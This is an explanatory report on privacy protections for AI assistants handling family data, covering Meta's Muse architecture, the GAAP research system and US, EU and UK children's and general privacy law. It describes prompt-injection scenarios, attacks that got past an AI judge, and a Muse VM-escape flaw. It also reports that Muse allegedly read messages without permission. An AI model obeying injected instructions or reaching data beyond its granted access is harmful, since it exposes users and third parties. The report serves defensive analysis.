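Some tools act before the user sends a message. Ten students tried one warning panel, which led most of them to remove at least some personal details. Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (*Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, 2026) studied a warning that estimates how many people match what a user has revealed. For example, about 170 million women live in the United States, but only about 11 million of them play tennis. Adding an age and a particular tennis court would reduce the number much further.

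The researchers showed 44 Reddit users unfinished comic strips about people who received such estimates, and asked them to write what happened next. In 79 of the 132 endings, the character avoided being identified. These were guesses about fictional people, so they don't show that seeing an estimate would change anyone's behaviour. The study also found that some designs could cause anxiety or lead people to censor themselves unnecessarily. For example, a parent who removes too much detail from a question about a sick child may get useless advice.

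The estimate is better suited to an anonymous forum than to an assistant, because an account with a name and a payment card already identifies its owner. Redaction software can remove names and telephone numbers or replace them with placeholders, but the remaining text may still reveal a lot about the writer, as the experiment with redacted chat histories showed. The software also can't remove details the task requires, such as a child's date of birth on a booking form. If it runs on the provider's servers, the provider has already received the original text.

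With a connector, which fetches emails without anyone pressing send, redaction would have to work unattended.

### Muse's separate machine and its monitor

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), Meta's technical account of the agent, explains that the company designed Muse on the assumption that it may be under attack. Each user's virtual machine has two parts. Muse works with files and runs programs in one, called the runtime cell. The other holds passwords and other credentials, along with the safety software.

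Suppose a stranger sends Joanna an email with hidden instructions to forward her inbox. Separate AI models inspect the input and output of Muse's main model and may detect the attack. If they miss it, Muse may try to obey, but even administrator powers inside the cell do not give it control of the rest of the machine. Its message must also pass a monitor called Sentinel to reach the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whether an existing permission covers the transfer. If none does, Joanna receives a request for approval. This request doesn't pass through the model, so the attacker's text cannot change its wording.

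This arrangement protects passwords well but is less effective against disclosures the user's permissions already cover. A monitor that checks for a matching permission would find one in a case like Matt Robb's keyboard sale, where the user had chosen "always allow".

Sheasha says Muse also sends "limited data" off the machine in normal use, for telemetry (technical reports on how the software is running) and inference (producing the model's answers). XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) compares Meta's account with what users found on their own machines. One user, Rohan Adwankar, confirmed that his machine had two layers of isolation and that the browser ran on a different virtual machine. His findings support Meta's description, but he examined only his own environment.

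The design puts credentials and data from every connected service in one place, so a failure could expose a great deal. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. The flaw shows that the isolation can fail, though it is not evidence that anyone lost data, because Meta fixed it before the public launch. Meta now pays outside researchers up to $300,000 for reporting flaws, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

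### Approval prompts

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, a guideline for developers, lists three abilities that are dangerous in combination: reading material from untrusted sources, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two at once unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. A family assistant that reads incoming email, can see the children's timetable and sends replies has all three, so the rule requires supervision, which usually means asking the user.

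An approval prompt can stop a disclosure that every other check has missed, because the user has information the software lacks. Robb, for example, knew he wasn't expecting a visitor. The prompt works only if it shows what the agent will send and to whom, and if the user reads it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. Claude Code's typical user is a software developer, who can judge its requests better than most parents could.

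Anthropic reduced prompts by 84% by confining the tool to an area where it could work with little risk. Meta uses a similar compromise for Muse. Its executives told Axios that people who face constant requests start approving them without thinking, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks continue if the user has already authorised them. This saves the user's attention for important decisions, but it depends on Meta's view of which actions are sensitive. Joanna might regard a message about who collects Ella on Friday as highly sensitive, even though it looks routine.

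### How GAAP tracks individual items

GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) is a research system that Stanley and colleagues first described in April 2026 and later revised. It asks about specific pieces of information and the people or companies that would receive them. It uses information flow control, which labels data at its source and applies the same label to anything made from it.

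Suppose Joanna wants an agent to complete a school trip form through a connector. GAAP would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. Joanna asks the agent to fill in Ella's form, without typing that Ella has diabetes. That fact is in GAAP's private store under the name "Ella's medical condition". The model sees the name but not the fact.
2. The model writes a plan that looks up the item, adds it to the form and sends the form to the school.
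3. An ordinary program, with no AI in it, carries out the plan. It fetches the fact and labels everything that contains or depends on it.
4. Before the form leaves, GAAP checks whether Joanna has allowed the school to receive Ella's medical condition. If she has not yet decided, GAAP pauses and asks. She can allow it once or have GAAP remember her answer.
5. GAAP records the disclosure. If Joanna later asks the agent to forward the school's confirmation to Dan, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing Ella's condition and checks whether Dan may have it.

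The labels also cover information that an action could reveal indirectly. If the plan emails the school nurse only when a child has diabetes, sending the email at all reveals the diagnosis. GAAP therefore labels every step that depends on whether the child has diabetes.

GAAP's questions are useful only if someone has written a short description of what each connector does, such as a note that sending an email discloses its contents to the recipient. Without these descriptions, GAAP might request permission to share every file with everyone the email service can reach, when it could request permission to share one file with one address.

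#### What it guarantees

GAAP guarantees that private data goes only to recipients the user has approved. The guarantee holds even if an attacker reads every prompt, controls everything the model writes and runs some of the connected services. GAAP also treats the model's provider as an outside party, so private data does not reach the model without the user's permission.

This guarantee is strong, but it holds only if GAAP's own program works correctly, the connector descriptions are accurate, and the user keeps private facts out of the prompt. The last condition is hard to meet, since the studies of ChatGPT histories found that people routinely type personal information into their requests. Stanley and colleagues suggest adding a tool that removes this information, but users would then have to trust that tool as well. GAAP also doesn't hide the timing of requests or stop an attacker from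 making the agent do other damage, such as deleting appointments.

GAAP tracks where information came from, not how much a message reveals. If the woman with the clinic appointment let GAAP share that calendar entry with her manager, "She is not free before noon" and "She has an oncology appointment" would carry the same label. To approve only the first message, she would need a separate connector function for free and busy times. A saved permission also records only an item and a recipient. It omits the terms on which the user shared the information, which contextual integrity treats as part of the flow.

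#### What it costs

The researchers tried seven attacks on each of 20 tasks. None worked against GAAP, but each worked on at least one task against an agent with no added protection. Five sometimes got past a second AI model that judged each action, and five got past Conseca, a system that writes rules for each task. The researchers chose the attacks and built the test themselves, so the result mainly confirms that GAAP works as designed.

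GAAP completed two fewer of those 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. On AgentDojo, an existing set of 97 tasks, the two performed about equally. On AgentDyn, which has 60 tasks that require more adjustment along the way, GAAP did 10% worse. An earlier system of this kind, CaMeL, completed none of the AgentDyn tasks because it could not revise its plan. GAAP can revise its plan if the user gives the model access to intermediate results, and it carries the labels on those results into the new plan.

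Some failures came from planning too early. In one task, the plan barred the agent from repeating a purchase, so it gave up when the shop asked for a one-time code and another attempt. For both existing sets of tasks, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure. Those scores therefore measure how much GAAP's way of planning reduces performance, but not what happens when a user refuses.

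GAAP was also slower, averaging 188 seconds per task across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, compared with 28 for the unprotected agent. It raised model fees from about $0.18 to $0.51 per task. A parent may not mind waiting three minutes for a form, but the added fees would matter to a company with millions of users.

In a separate run of 100 tasks with GAAP, the user received an average of 1.5 questions per task. The average would have been 3.8 without saved answers. There were many chances to reuse answers because 80 of the tasks were variations on the other 20. Families also repeat many tasks, but a new school or babysitter would bring new questions.

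At 1.5 questions per task, a parent who gave the agent 20 tasks a week would answer about 30 questions. The researchers didn't test whether people would read them carefully, because they used permissions set in advance wherever they could and answered the remaining requests themselves. GAAP enforces whatever the user approves, including any bad decisions Joanna makes by approving everything out of habit.

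### Rules set by Apple and Google

Companies that control devices and accounts can limit other companies' assistants. Haslam (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, reports that Muse surprised a journalist by referring to confidential messages that it had no permission to read on an iPhone and a Mac. This single report does not establish how Muse obtained the messages. But a week earlier, Meta had announced a feature that lets Muse operate apps on a user's Mac, and isolating Muse's cloud machine does not limit what it reads on a laptop.

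The operating system can control an assistant's access to personal data. In October 2026, Apple announced controls on what agents can access on a Mac. macOS already requires the user's permission before an app reads contacts or calendars, and a broader setting called Full Disk Access can give an app access to mail and messages. Unlike an agent maker's promise, a limit in the operating system applies whether or not the agent behaves as intended. However, it cannot stop Muse from reading a Gmail account through a connector in the cloud. It also gives Apple power over products that compete with Siri.

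Google sets contractual limits on outside apps that connect to Gmail and Google Calendar. Developers may use the data for features the user can see, but may not sell it or use it for advertising. They also may not use it to train general AI models, though they may personalise a model for that user. Their staff may read a user's data only in limited circumstances, such as with the user's consent or to investigate a security problem. Apps that store Gmail data on their own servers generally have to pass a security assessment, which is an added expense for small developers.

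These rules are stricter than many consumer terms and protect the people who wrote the emails as well as the account holder. But the app still receives readable data, so Google has to detect violations and act on them. The rules for outside apps also do not cover emails that a user pastes into a chat or forwards to an assistant, or Google's own use of the account.

### Why one secure part is not enough

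*Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, published in September 2026, argues that testing a model or any other single part cannot establish that an assistant protects privacy. Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, describe four ways in which information can leak:

- **Data access:** the assistant retrieves or sends more than the task needs.
- **Inference:** it works out something sensitive that the user never stated.
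- **Behaviour:** its recommendations or actions let someone else learn a private fact.
- **Composition:** several harmless details reveal something when someone combines them.

An assistant might read a single calendar entry about a clinic visit, infer an illness, and then suggest suitable recipes on a kitchen screen. A visitor who sees those suggestions several times could guess the diagnosis, even though the assistant never mentioned it. A test that searched each reply for the name of the illness would not detect this leak.

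Salha-Galvan and Xu propose that audits follow an assistant over many interactions and examine what it retrieves and passes between its parts. They also want auditors to test for inferences and indirect disclosures, and to measure usefulness alongside privacy. They support the proposal with examples rather than an experiment. Such audits would be expensive, and outsiders could carry out only some of them without the company's cooperation, because they can't normally see what happens inside a product. Unlike some protections for individual parts, the audits also offer no mathematical guarantee.

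A technical privacy guarantee may not cover every way an assistant can expose information. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one training example can influence a model, but a model that meets that standard could still reveal an appointment it had just read in the user's calendar. GAAP can guarantee that data goes only to approved recipients, but those recipients could still share it.

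### Keeping the provider out

Processing data on the user's own device can prevent a company from reading it. A phone can search messages or summarise a calendar without sending either to a server, but it can run only relatively small models, uses its battery to do so, and can't work on a task while it is off. An assistant on a phone can still send information to someone who shouldn't have it.

In 2024, Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute to handle requests that are too demanding for the user's device. Apple says its servers use the data only to answer the request, keep none of it and give staff no way to read it. It publishes the server software so that outside researchers can inspect it, and the user's device won't send data to a server running any other software. Stanley and colleagues point out that such systems protect data only while a model or search is processing it. These systems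 don't, for example, stop an agent from putting a diagnosis in an email.

Meta plans something similar for Muse. On the current machine, only company policy stops Meta from reading the data. The planned Confidential VM would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so that, in Meta's words, "not even Meta can access it". SiliconANGLE reports that it would run in a trusted execution environment, protected hardware that hides data from whoever operates the server. Meta promised this version for later in 2026, but does not appear to have released it by early December. Encrypting the machine would not be enough by itself, because Muse sends data elsewhere for the model to process, and that step would need equal protection.

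Meta's experience with WhatsApp shows how difficult this is. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security company's audit of a feature that summarises encrypted messages inside similar hardware. The company found several flaws that broke the promised privacy, all of which Meta fixed. The audit took place before launch, which supports the case for independent inspection, but the flaws are also a reason not to rely on the hardware alone.

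The table compares what these designs would mean for the school secretary's email about Ella's test strips.

| Design | Can the provider read the email? | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Processing only on the phone | No | The email stays on the phone |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple says it cannot | Server design that outsiders can inspect |
| Muse's current machine | Yes | Company policy |
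| Muse's planned Confidential VM | Meta says it will not be able to | A key that only the user holds |
| GAAP on the user's computer | Only if the user allows it | GAAP's permission check |
| GAAP on the provider's servers | Yes | Company policy |

Preventing the provider from reading conversations also has drawbacks for users. The company will find it harder to investigate abuse or diagnose faults, and it may be unable to recover the data of someone who loses their encryption key.

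Without that exclusion, protecting data from outsiders doesn't limit how the provider uses it. Even if Muse's isolation worked perfectly, Meta could use Joanna's data in any way its terms allow, and it could change those terms later.

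## Laws on children's and school data

Several laws give children's information extra protection. Of the two main US laws, one covers information a child gives to an online service, and the other covers information a school holds in its records. Neither covers a parent forwarding a school email to an assistant. European data protection law applies to information about a child whoever supplied it, although its special rules for children mostly concern those who use a service themselves.

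### COPPA and children who use online services

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 covers children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it through a rule that applies to websites, apps and devices directed to children, and to general-audience services if the company actually knows that it is collecting personal information from a child. Voice assistants and smart speakers can fall under the rule, according to the FTC's *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide*, which gives the views of the agency's staff.

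A company that sells a homework assistant for ten-year-olds generally has to tell a parent what it will collect and why, and get the parent's consent, before it collects a child's name or voice. It also has to make a reasonable effort to check that the person consenting is the parent, for example through a card payment, a video call with trained staff, or a comparison of the parent's face with photo identification. The parent can later see what the company has collected, have it deleted and refuse further collection. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

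COPPA doesn't require an assistant for adults, such as Muse, to ask users their age. If Ella, the 11-year-old in the invented family, borrows her mother Joanna's tablet, the company has no duties under COPPA until it knows that a child is using the service. An email from a worried parent would establish that knowledge. FTC staff suggest that a child's post about attending elementary school could too, but it is less certain that a company "knows" what a child typed in a private chat that only software has processed.

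The FTC considers a product's appearance, any animated characters, its marketing and evidence of who uses it when deciding whether it is directed to children, so an age limit in the terms of service does not settle the question. Muse Charm's toy-like appearance would support treating it as a children's product, though Meta markets it to adults, which would count against this.

### What changed in 2025

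The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the rule for the first time since 2013. The amendments took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them.

The *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, as published in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), now bars companies from keeping a child's information indefinitely. Companies already had to delete the information once they no longer needed it for the purpose they collected it for. The current rule also requires them to publish a retention policy that gives the business need for keeping the information and a timeframe for deleting it.

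Another change requires a company to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC says that disclosures for advertising, for payment, or "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral. If a start-up builds the homework assistant on another company's language model, sending the child's question to that model for an answer is probably integral. If the model's developer also wants to train on the question, the start-up needs the parent's separate consent.

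The requirement for separate consent covers only disclosure to third parties. A company that trains its own model on what children tell it does not need a second consent, but it must still describe that use in its notice to parents and follow the retention limits.

The amended rule also covers voiceprints and facial templates. A company may collect a recording of a child's voice without parental consent if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request, collects no other personal information, and deletes the recording immediately afterwards. An assistant that kept the recording to improve its speech recognition would not qualify for this exception.

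### Information that a parent supplies

Joanna's assistant has information about Ella's school, bus stop and clinic visits, but COPPA almost certainly doesn't protect it, because none of it came from Ella. According to the staff guide, COPPA doesn't apply to information about children that companies collect online from parents or other adults, or to photographs of children that adults upload to a general-audience site.

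The rule's wording supports this reading. It defines collection as gathering personal information "from a child", and a company's main duties depend on that definition, although the rule's opening refers to information "from and about children", which might suggest broader coverage. The staff guide does not bind the FTC's commissioners, but in 2025 the Commission itself took the same view of information that companies infer about children. It agreed that such inferences can be sensitive, but concluded that the Act does not allow it to regulate those drawn from sources other than a child. If the Commission is right, only Congress can extend the law to information about children that comes from other sources.

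Because COPPA covers information collected from children, it produces some odd results. It can protect the fact that Joanna works late on Thursdays if her daughter Ella tells a children's app, but not the fact that Ella is home alone on Thursdays if Joanna tells her own assistant. Services aimed primarily at children are a partial exception, because they have to assume that anyone uploading a photograph is a child.

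The gap makes sense because Congress was worried about marketers getting information from children too young to understand the risks, and it let parents decide whether to share it. A parent who supplies the information has already made that decision. But COPPA also requires companies to secure the information and delete it when they no longer need it, and Joanna loses those protections too.

### The Alexa case

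In 2023 the US government accused Amazon of breaking COPPA with its voice assistant, Alexa. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, each linked to a parent's, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely by default. When parents asked Amazon to delete the recordings, it removed some files but kept written transcripts, which it could use to develop products. For at least a year, 30,000 employees had access to Alexa users' recordings, including many who had no business need for it.

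Amazon settled for $25 million, or about $31 for each child's profile, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. Tech.co's *Amazon Hit With $25m Fine Over How it Handles Children's Data* dates the court order to 19 July. Under the order, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, Amazon must delete child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them. It also may not use children's information to create or improve products after a parent has told it to delete that information.

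The government also accused Amazon of deceiving adults about whether they could delete their own recordings and location data. This accusation relied on a general law against unfair and deceptive business practices, not on COPPA. That law is more useful to Joanna because if a company promised to delete what she had told it about Ella and then kept a copy, the FTC could act on the broken promise, even though Ella had supplied nothing. However, such a claim depends on what the company promised.

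More recent actions have not tested how the law treats information from parents. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about companion chatbots, but its concern was children who use them. In August 2026, CBS News' *TikTok to pay $400 million to settle claims* (2026) reported a much larger COPPA settlement over a video app. The next month, MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that a federal judge had refused to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier order against TikTok.

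### FERPA and the forwarded school message

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), passed in 1974, applies to schools and education authorities that receive funds from the US Department of Education. Many private schools receive none. The US Department of Education's *FERPA* defines education records as those that relate directly to a student and are kept by the school or someone acting for it. Parents can inspect these records and ask for corrections, and the school generally needs their consent before sharing identifiable information with outsiders.

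The school office emailed Joanna about Ella's test strips and juice. If the school keeps a copy in Ella's file, that copy is probably an education record, and the office could not simply send it to an AI company. The office can send the email to Joanna because she is Ella's parent.

People who receive school records normally may not pass them on without a parent's consent. But the eCFR's *What limitations apply to the redisclosure of information?* lists exceptions, including one for records that a school gives to the student's own parent, so Joanna may forward the email to anyone she likes. FERPA places no duties on the assistant's maker when the email arrives, because the company is not acting for the school.

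Other school material has less protection from the start. Schools may treat names, photographs, awards and sports team membership as directory information, which they can publish unless a parent has opted out. A newsletter that names prize-winners usually falls into this category. The class contact list that reached Joanna came from another parent, so it was probably never a school record.

The same AI company can be bound by FERPA's limits if the school hires it. A school may share records with a contractor without parental consent if the contractor does work that employees would otherwise do, the school directly controls how the contractor uses the records, and the contractor follows the limits on reusing and sharing them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* explains that a school can exercise this control through a contract, and that some people have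 called the arrangement a loophole. The arrangement still gives the school a say over what happens to the records, which it doesn't have when Joanna chooses the assistant.

On 1 December 2026, lawyers for a group of parents filed a class action against Google in a federal court in Texas, asking the court to make the company disable AI features in its education products. The parents come from eight states, according to *Parents file lawsuit seeking to block Google's AI tools in school systems* (Mion, 2026). *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups that brought the case, lists harm to privacy among the complaints. No court has ruled on the claims. They concern software that children have to use at school, so even a complete victory would not change the rules on forwarded emails.

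The law on school technology is also unsettled. In 2024 the FTC proposed letting schools consent under COPPA on parents' behalf when they use software for education. It left the proposal out of the 2025 amendments to avoid conflicting with the Department of Education's planned changes to FERPA.

### State student-privacy laws

Many states regulate education companies directly. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act bars them from selling students' information, using it for targeted advertising, or building profiles of students for purposes unrelated to school. Unlike COPPA, it covers information supplied by parents as well as by students. But it applies only to services used primarily for school purposes and designed and marketed for those purposes, and it expressly excludes services for a general audience. It therefore doesn't cover Muse or ChatGPT's ordinary consumer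 service.

A family organiser such as Fambot is a closer case, because reading school messages is one of its main selling points. A parent could argue that helping families keep up with school is a school purpose. The company could reply that it works for the household and takes no direction from any school, which is probably the stronger argument.

New York's main student-privacy law, section 2-d of its Education Law, also does little to help Joanna. It regulates companies that receive student data under a contract with a school or education authority. A company that receives the same data from a parent has no such contract.

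### Children's data in the EU and the UK

Under the EU and UK GDPR, an email about Ella is her personal data, whoever sent it to the company. Joanna's use of the assistant for family life is generally exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover the company.

The GDPR's best-known rule on children covers online services offered directly to them. If such a service relies on consent to process a child's data and the child is below a set age, a parent must authorise the processing. The age is 16 unless a country sets a lower one, with a minimum of 13. Germany has kept 16, France chose 15 and the UK chose 13. This rule has little bearing on Joanna's assistant, because the company offers the service to her rather than to a child.

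A less well-known but more important provision requires a company that relies on its legitimate interests to use personal data to weigh them against the interests of the person concerned, "in particular where the data subject is a child". OpenAI relies on this ground in Europe to train on people's content, so it should take account of children whom parents describe, as well as teenagers who have accounts. This is difficult in practice because the company would first have to detect which messages are about children.

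The UK also has the Children's Code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code, which companies have had to follow since September 2021. It covers online services that are "likely to be accessed" by anyone under 18, even if they are not aimed at children. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, interprets "likely" as more probable than not. ChatGPT accepts users from the age of 13, so it meets the test. A service for adults can also meet it if enough children use it.

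Under the code's 15 standards, companies have to treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration, set privacy to high by default and collect only the data they need for the parts of a service that a child is actively using. If parents can monitor a child through the service, the child should see an obvious sign when they are doing so. That would help a teenager whose mother reads her chat history, but it would help Ella much less, because she has no account and the standards mainly concern children as users.

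### One email under each law

The table shows how these laws apply to the email about Ella's test strips and juice once Joanna forwards it to a general-purpose assistant for adults. Each row assumes that the family lives where the law applies and that Ella never uses the assistant.

| Law | Does it protect the assistant's copy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA | No | The email came from an adult |
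| FERPA | No | A parent may pass on her own child's records, and the company does not work for the school |
| California's student-privacy law | No | The assistant is for a general audience |
| EU and UK GDPR | Yes | The email is about Ella, whoever supplied it |
| UK Children's Code | Only if children are likely to use the assistant, and then only to a limited extent | Its standards mainly concern child users |

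If Ella forwarded the email herself and the company knew she was under 13, the first row could change to "yes", even though the information about her health would be the same.

### Parental choice and the child's own interest

There are good reasons to let parents decide what to share about their children. Parents are responsible for their children's health and safety, and a toddler cannot consent, so someone else has to decide. Sharing can also benefit the child, such as when a trip leader needs to know that a child has diabetes.

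A stricter consent rule could make privacy worse. COPPA's methods for checking that someone is a parent can involve identity documents or a scan of the parent's face. If companies had to run these checks whenever an adult mentioned a child, they would collect a great deal of new personal information. To get consent from the other 26 families on the class list, a company would have to identify the parents and contact them.

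But a child's interests can differ from a parent's. Joanna and Dan live apart, and an assistant that records every late return on a Sunday evening could supply evidence for a custody dispute. Joanna might want that record even if Ella doesn't want it to exist. The consequences of sharing also last longer for the child, who may be applying for jobs decades after a parent connected an inbox to save time. Parents' consent is often poorly informed, as the experiment with a children's learning app showed.

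The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has not ratified, gives children their own right to privacy and a say in decisions that affect them, which carries more weight as they mature. The UK's code draws on the convention, but its "best interests" standard is vague, and the companies that apply it have their own commercial interests. The standard could leave a company such as Meta to decide what parents may know about an 11-year-old, which few parents would want.

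Much of this conflict is within the family, and privacy law is poorly suited to resolving it. Limits on the company are easier to justify because they don't override the parent's decision to share. Joanna needs the assistant to read the email about test strips, but she gains almost nothing if the company keeps it for ten years or trains a model on it. Restricting both would protect Ella and leave her mother free to use the product.

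FERPA offers a model for handling children's data as they grow up, because it transfers parents' rights over school records to the student at 18. Ella could then inspect the school's copy of the email, but FERPA would give her no rights over the copy in her mother's assistant. A similar transfer would be harder to arrange for consumer products, because Joanna's account does not contain a separate file on Ella. One sentence about swapping a shift may mention both Joanna's job and Ella's illness, and Joanna and Ella each have a reasonable claim to decide what happens to it.

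## General privacy law and the options for tightening it

Laws on children's data do not cover most of a family calendar, because most of it concerns adults. General privacy law applies to the teacher's sick day, the neighbour's telephone number and the late shifts of Joanna, the mother in the invented family. This law is broad in the European Union and patchy in the United States.

### Purpose, minimisation and defaults under the GDPR

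The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied across the EU since 2018, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving. Article 5 sets out the main principles. Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars it from later using the data in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation allows it to process only what those purposes require. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large American technology companies in the EU, interprets this strictly in its *Principles of Data Protection*, saying that a company should use personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means.

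On that view, an assistant that only needs to know whether the woman with the clinic appointment is free at ten has no good reason to fetch the word "oncology". But the company writes the purpose, and can make it as broad as helping with anything. The requirement that purposes be specific is meant to prevent this. In 2013 the EU's privacy regulators gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague, and an assistant's purpose of "helping you run your life" is hardly more precise.

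Article 25 of the Regulation applies the same idea to settings. By default, a company may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limits how much data it collects, how far it uses the data, how long it keeps it and who can see it. The article's first paragraph, on privacy by design, lets companies take cost into account, but the second, on defaults, does not mention cost.

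This seems to rule out a training setting that is on by default. But a company can reply that training is a separate purpose, which its policy discloses, and that it needs the conversations for that purpose. The question is then whether the company has a lawful ground for training at all. Most companies rely on legitimate interests, so they must show that their interest is real, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the EU's national regulators, accepted that an AI developer could in principle pass this test. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. A company would find it much harder to justify training on a school secretary's private emails, since she did not publish them and has no reason to expect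 them to be used this way.

### Health and other special categories

The GDPR prohibits companies from processing special categories of data, such as health data, unless a listed exception applies. A company also needs an ordinary lawful ground, according to Europrivacy's summary of the European Data Protection Board's views on collecting data from websites. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that the special categories include data from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact, so a clinic's address in a calendar may well count.

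The usual exception for an assistant is the user's explicit consent. Joanna can consent for herself and probably for her 11-year-old daughter Ella, but not for her aunt, whose cancer she mentioned in an email. No other exception obviously covers the aunt's information. Taken literally, the rule would prevent a company from reading almost any family inbox.

Regulators have not gone that far. According to Europrivacy's summary, a court ruling on search engines may help companies that pick up sensitive data incidentally, if they do what they reasonably can to avoid collecting and spreading it. The Board also says that there is no general exemption and that each case needs its own assessment. The Board was discussing web scraping, so applying this to a connected inbox is a guess.

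### The household exemption

The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone who keeps an address book would have to explain it to the people listed. According to gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*, the exemption can cover correspondence, keeping addresses and using social networks, but the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for these activities. Joanna may therefore be free to put the class contact list into an assistant, but the assistant's maker has to justify what it does with the list.

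Joanna's own exemption is less certain than it sounds. In 2014 the EU's highest court refused the exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Van Mil and Quintais (2022), in *A Matter of (Joint) control?*, used Google Assistant as a case study and concluded that individual users will probably be joint controllers with Google for at least collecting other people's data, and possibly for transmitting it. A controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and most of the GDPR's duties fall on controllers. If Joanna were one, she might have to tell the other 26 families what she had done with their numbers. Van Mil and Quintais treat this outcome as a sign that the rules overreach, and pursuing her would be a poor use of a regulator's time.

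The household exemption covers only personal or household activities. A teacher who connects a school inbox to an assistant isn't acting as a private person, and the school is responsible for the resulting data processing. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is the Spanish regulator's guidance for such organisations. According to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*, the guidance stresses that they remain responsible when an agent does the processing.

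The guidance is one of the more detailed documents a European regulator has published on agents, but enforcement is less advanced. TechGDPR reports that in 2026 the AEPD also sent the European Data Protection Board a note about *Your AI assistant is leaking your conversations*, a preliminary study from the research institute Imdea Networks. The study examined whether trackers in popular AI systems would let companies such as Google, Meta and TikTok access information from those systems. The note imposes no penalty, but regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover and ban it from processing the data.

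### The Digital Omnibus is not yet law

The EU may soon loosen these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. The part on data protection has not been adopted. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February.

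The governments rejected one of the Commission's main ideas, narrowing the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). But they accepted a clause that would let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests, with a right for people to object. The same governments had explicitly opposed that clause in April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Their October text would also let companies use sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, with what The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) describes as added safeguards.

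Supporters and critics disagree about how much the AI clause would change. Companies already rely on legitimate interests, so supporters can present the clause as a clarification. The Austrian campaign group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, argues in *AI* (2026) that the clause would make processing "in the context of AI" lawful almost automatically, including the processing of data about people who have never been customers of an AI company. The group adds that the safeguards in the text only repeat existing duties.

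If noyb is right about the wording, the secretary's email about Ella's test strips would lose its best protection, the requirement that the company weigh the secretary's and Ella's interests before using it. The right to object would help neither of them much, because the secretary doesn't know which companies have her emails, and ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a trained model. noyb is a campaigning organisation and its language is heated ("digital expropriation"), but its objection about non-users is serious.

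### The FTC and the Path address books

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The closest substitute is the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces and which the government also used against Amazon over Alexa. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

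The best precedent for contacts is the FTC's 2013 settlement with Path, a social network. Path's iPhone app let users add friends by searching their phone's contacts, but according to the FTC, it uploaded the address book even when users chose another way to add friends. It stored any names, postal addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses and dates of birth it found, although Path's privacy policy said that it automatically collected only technical details such as the user's IP address. Path agreed to set up a privacy programme and have it independently assessed every two years for 20 years.

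Path also paid $800,000, but for violating COPPA by letting about 3,000 children under 13 sign up without their parents' consent. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first act of deception alone. It can get an order and then fine the company for breaking it.

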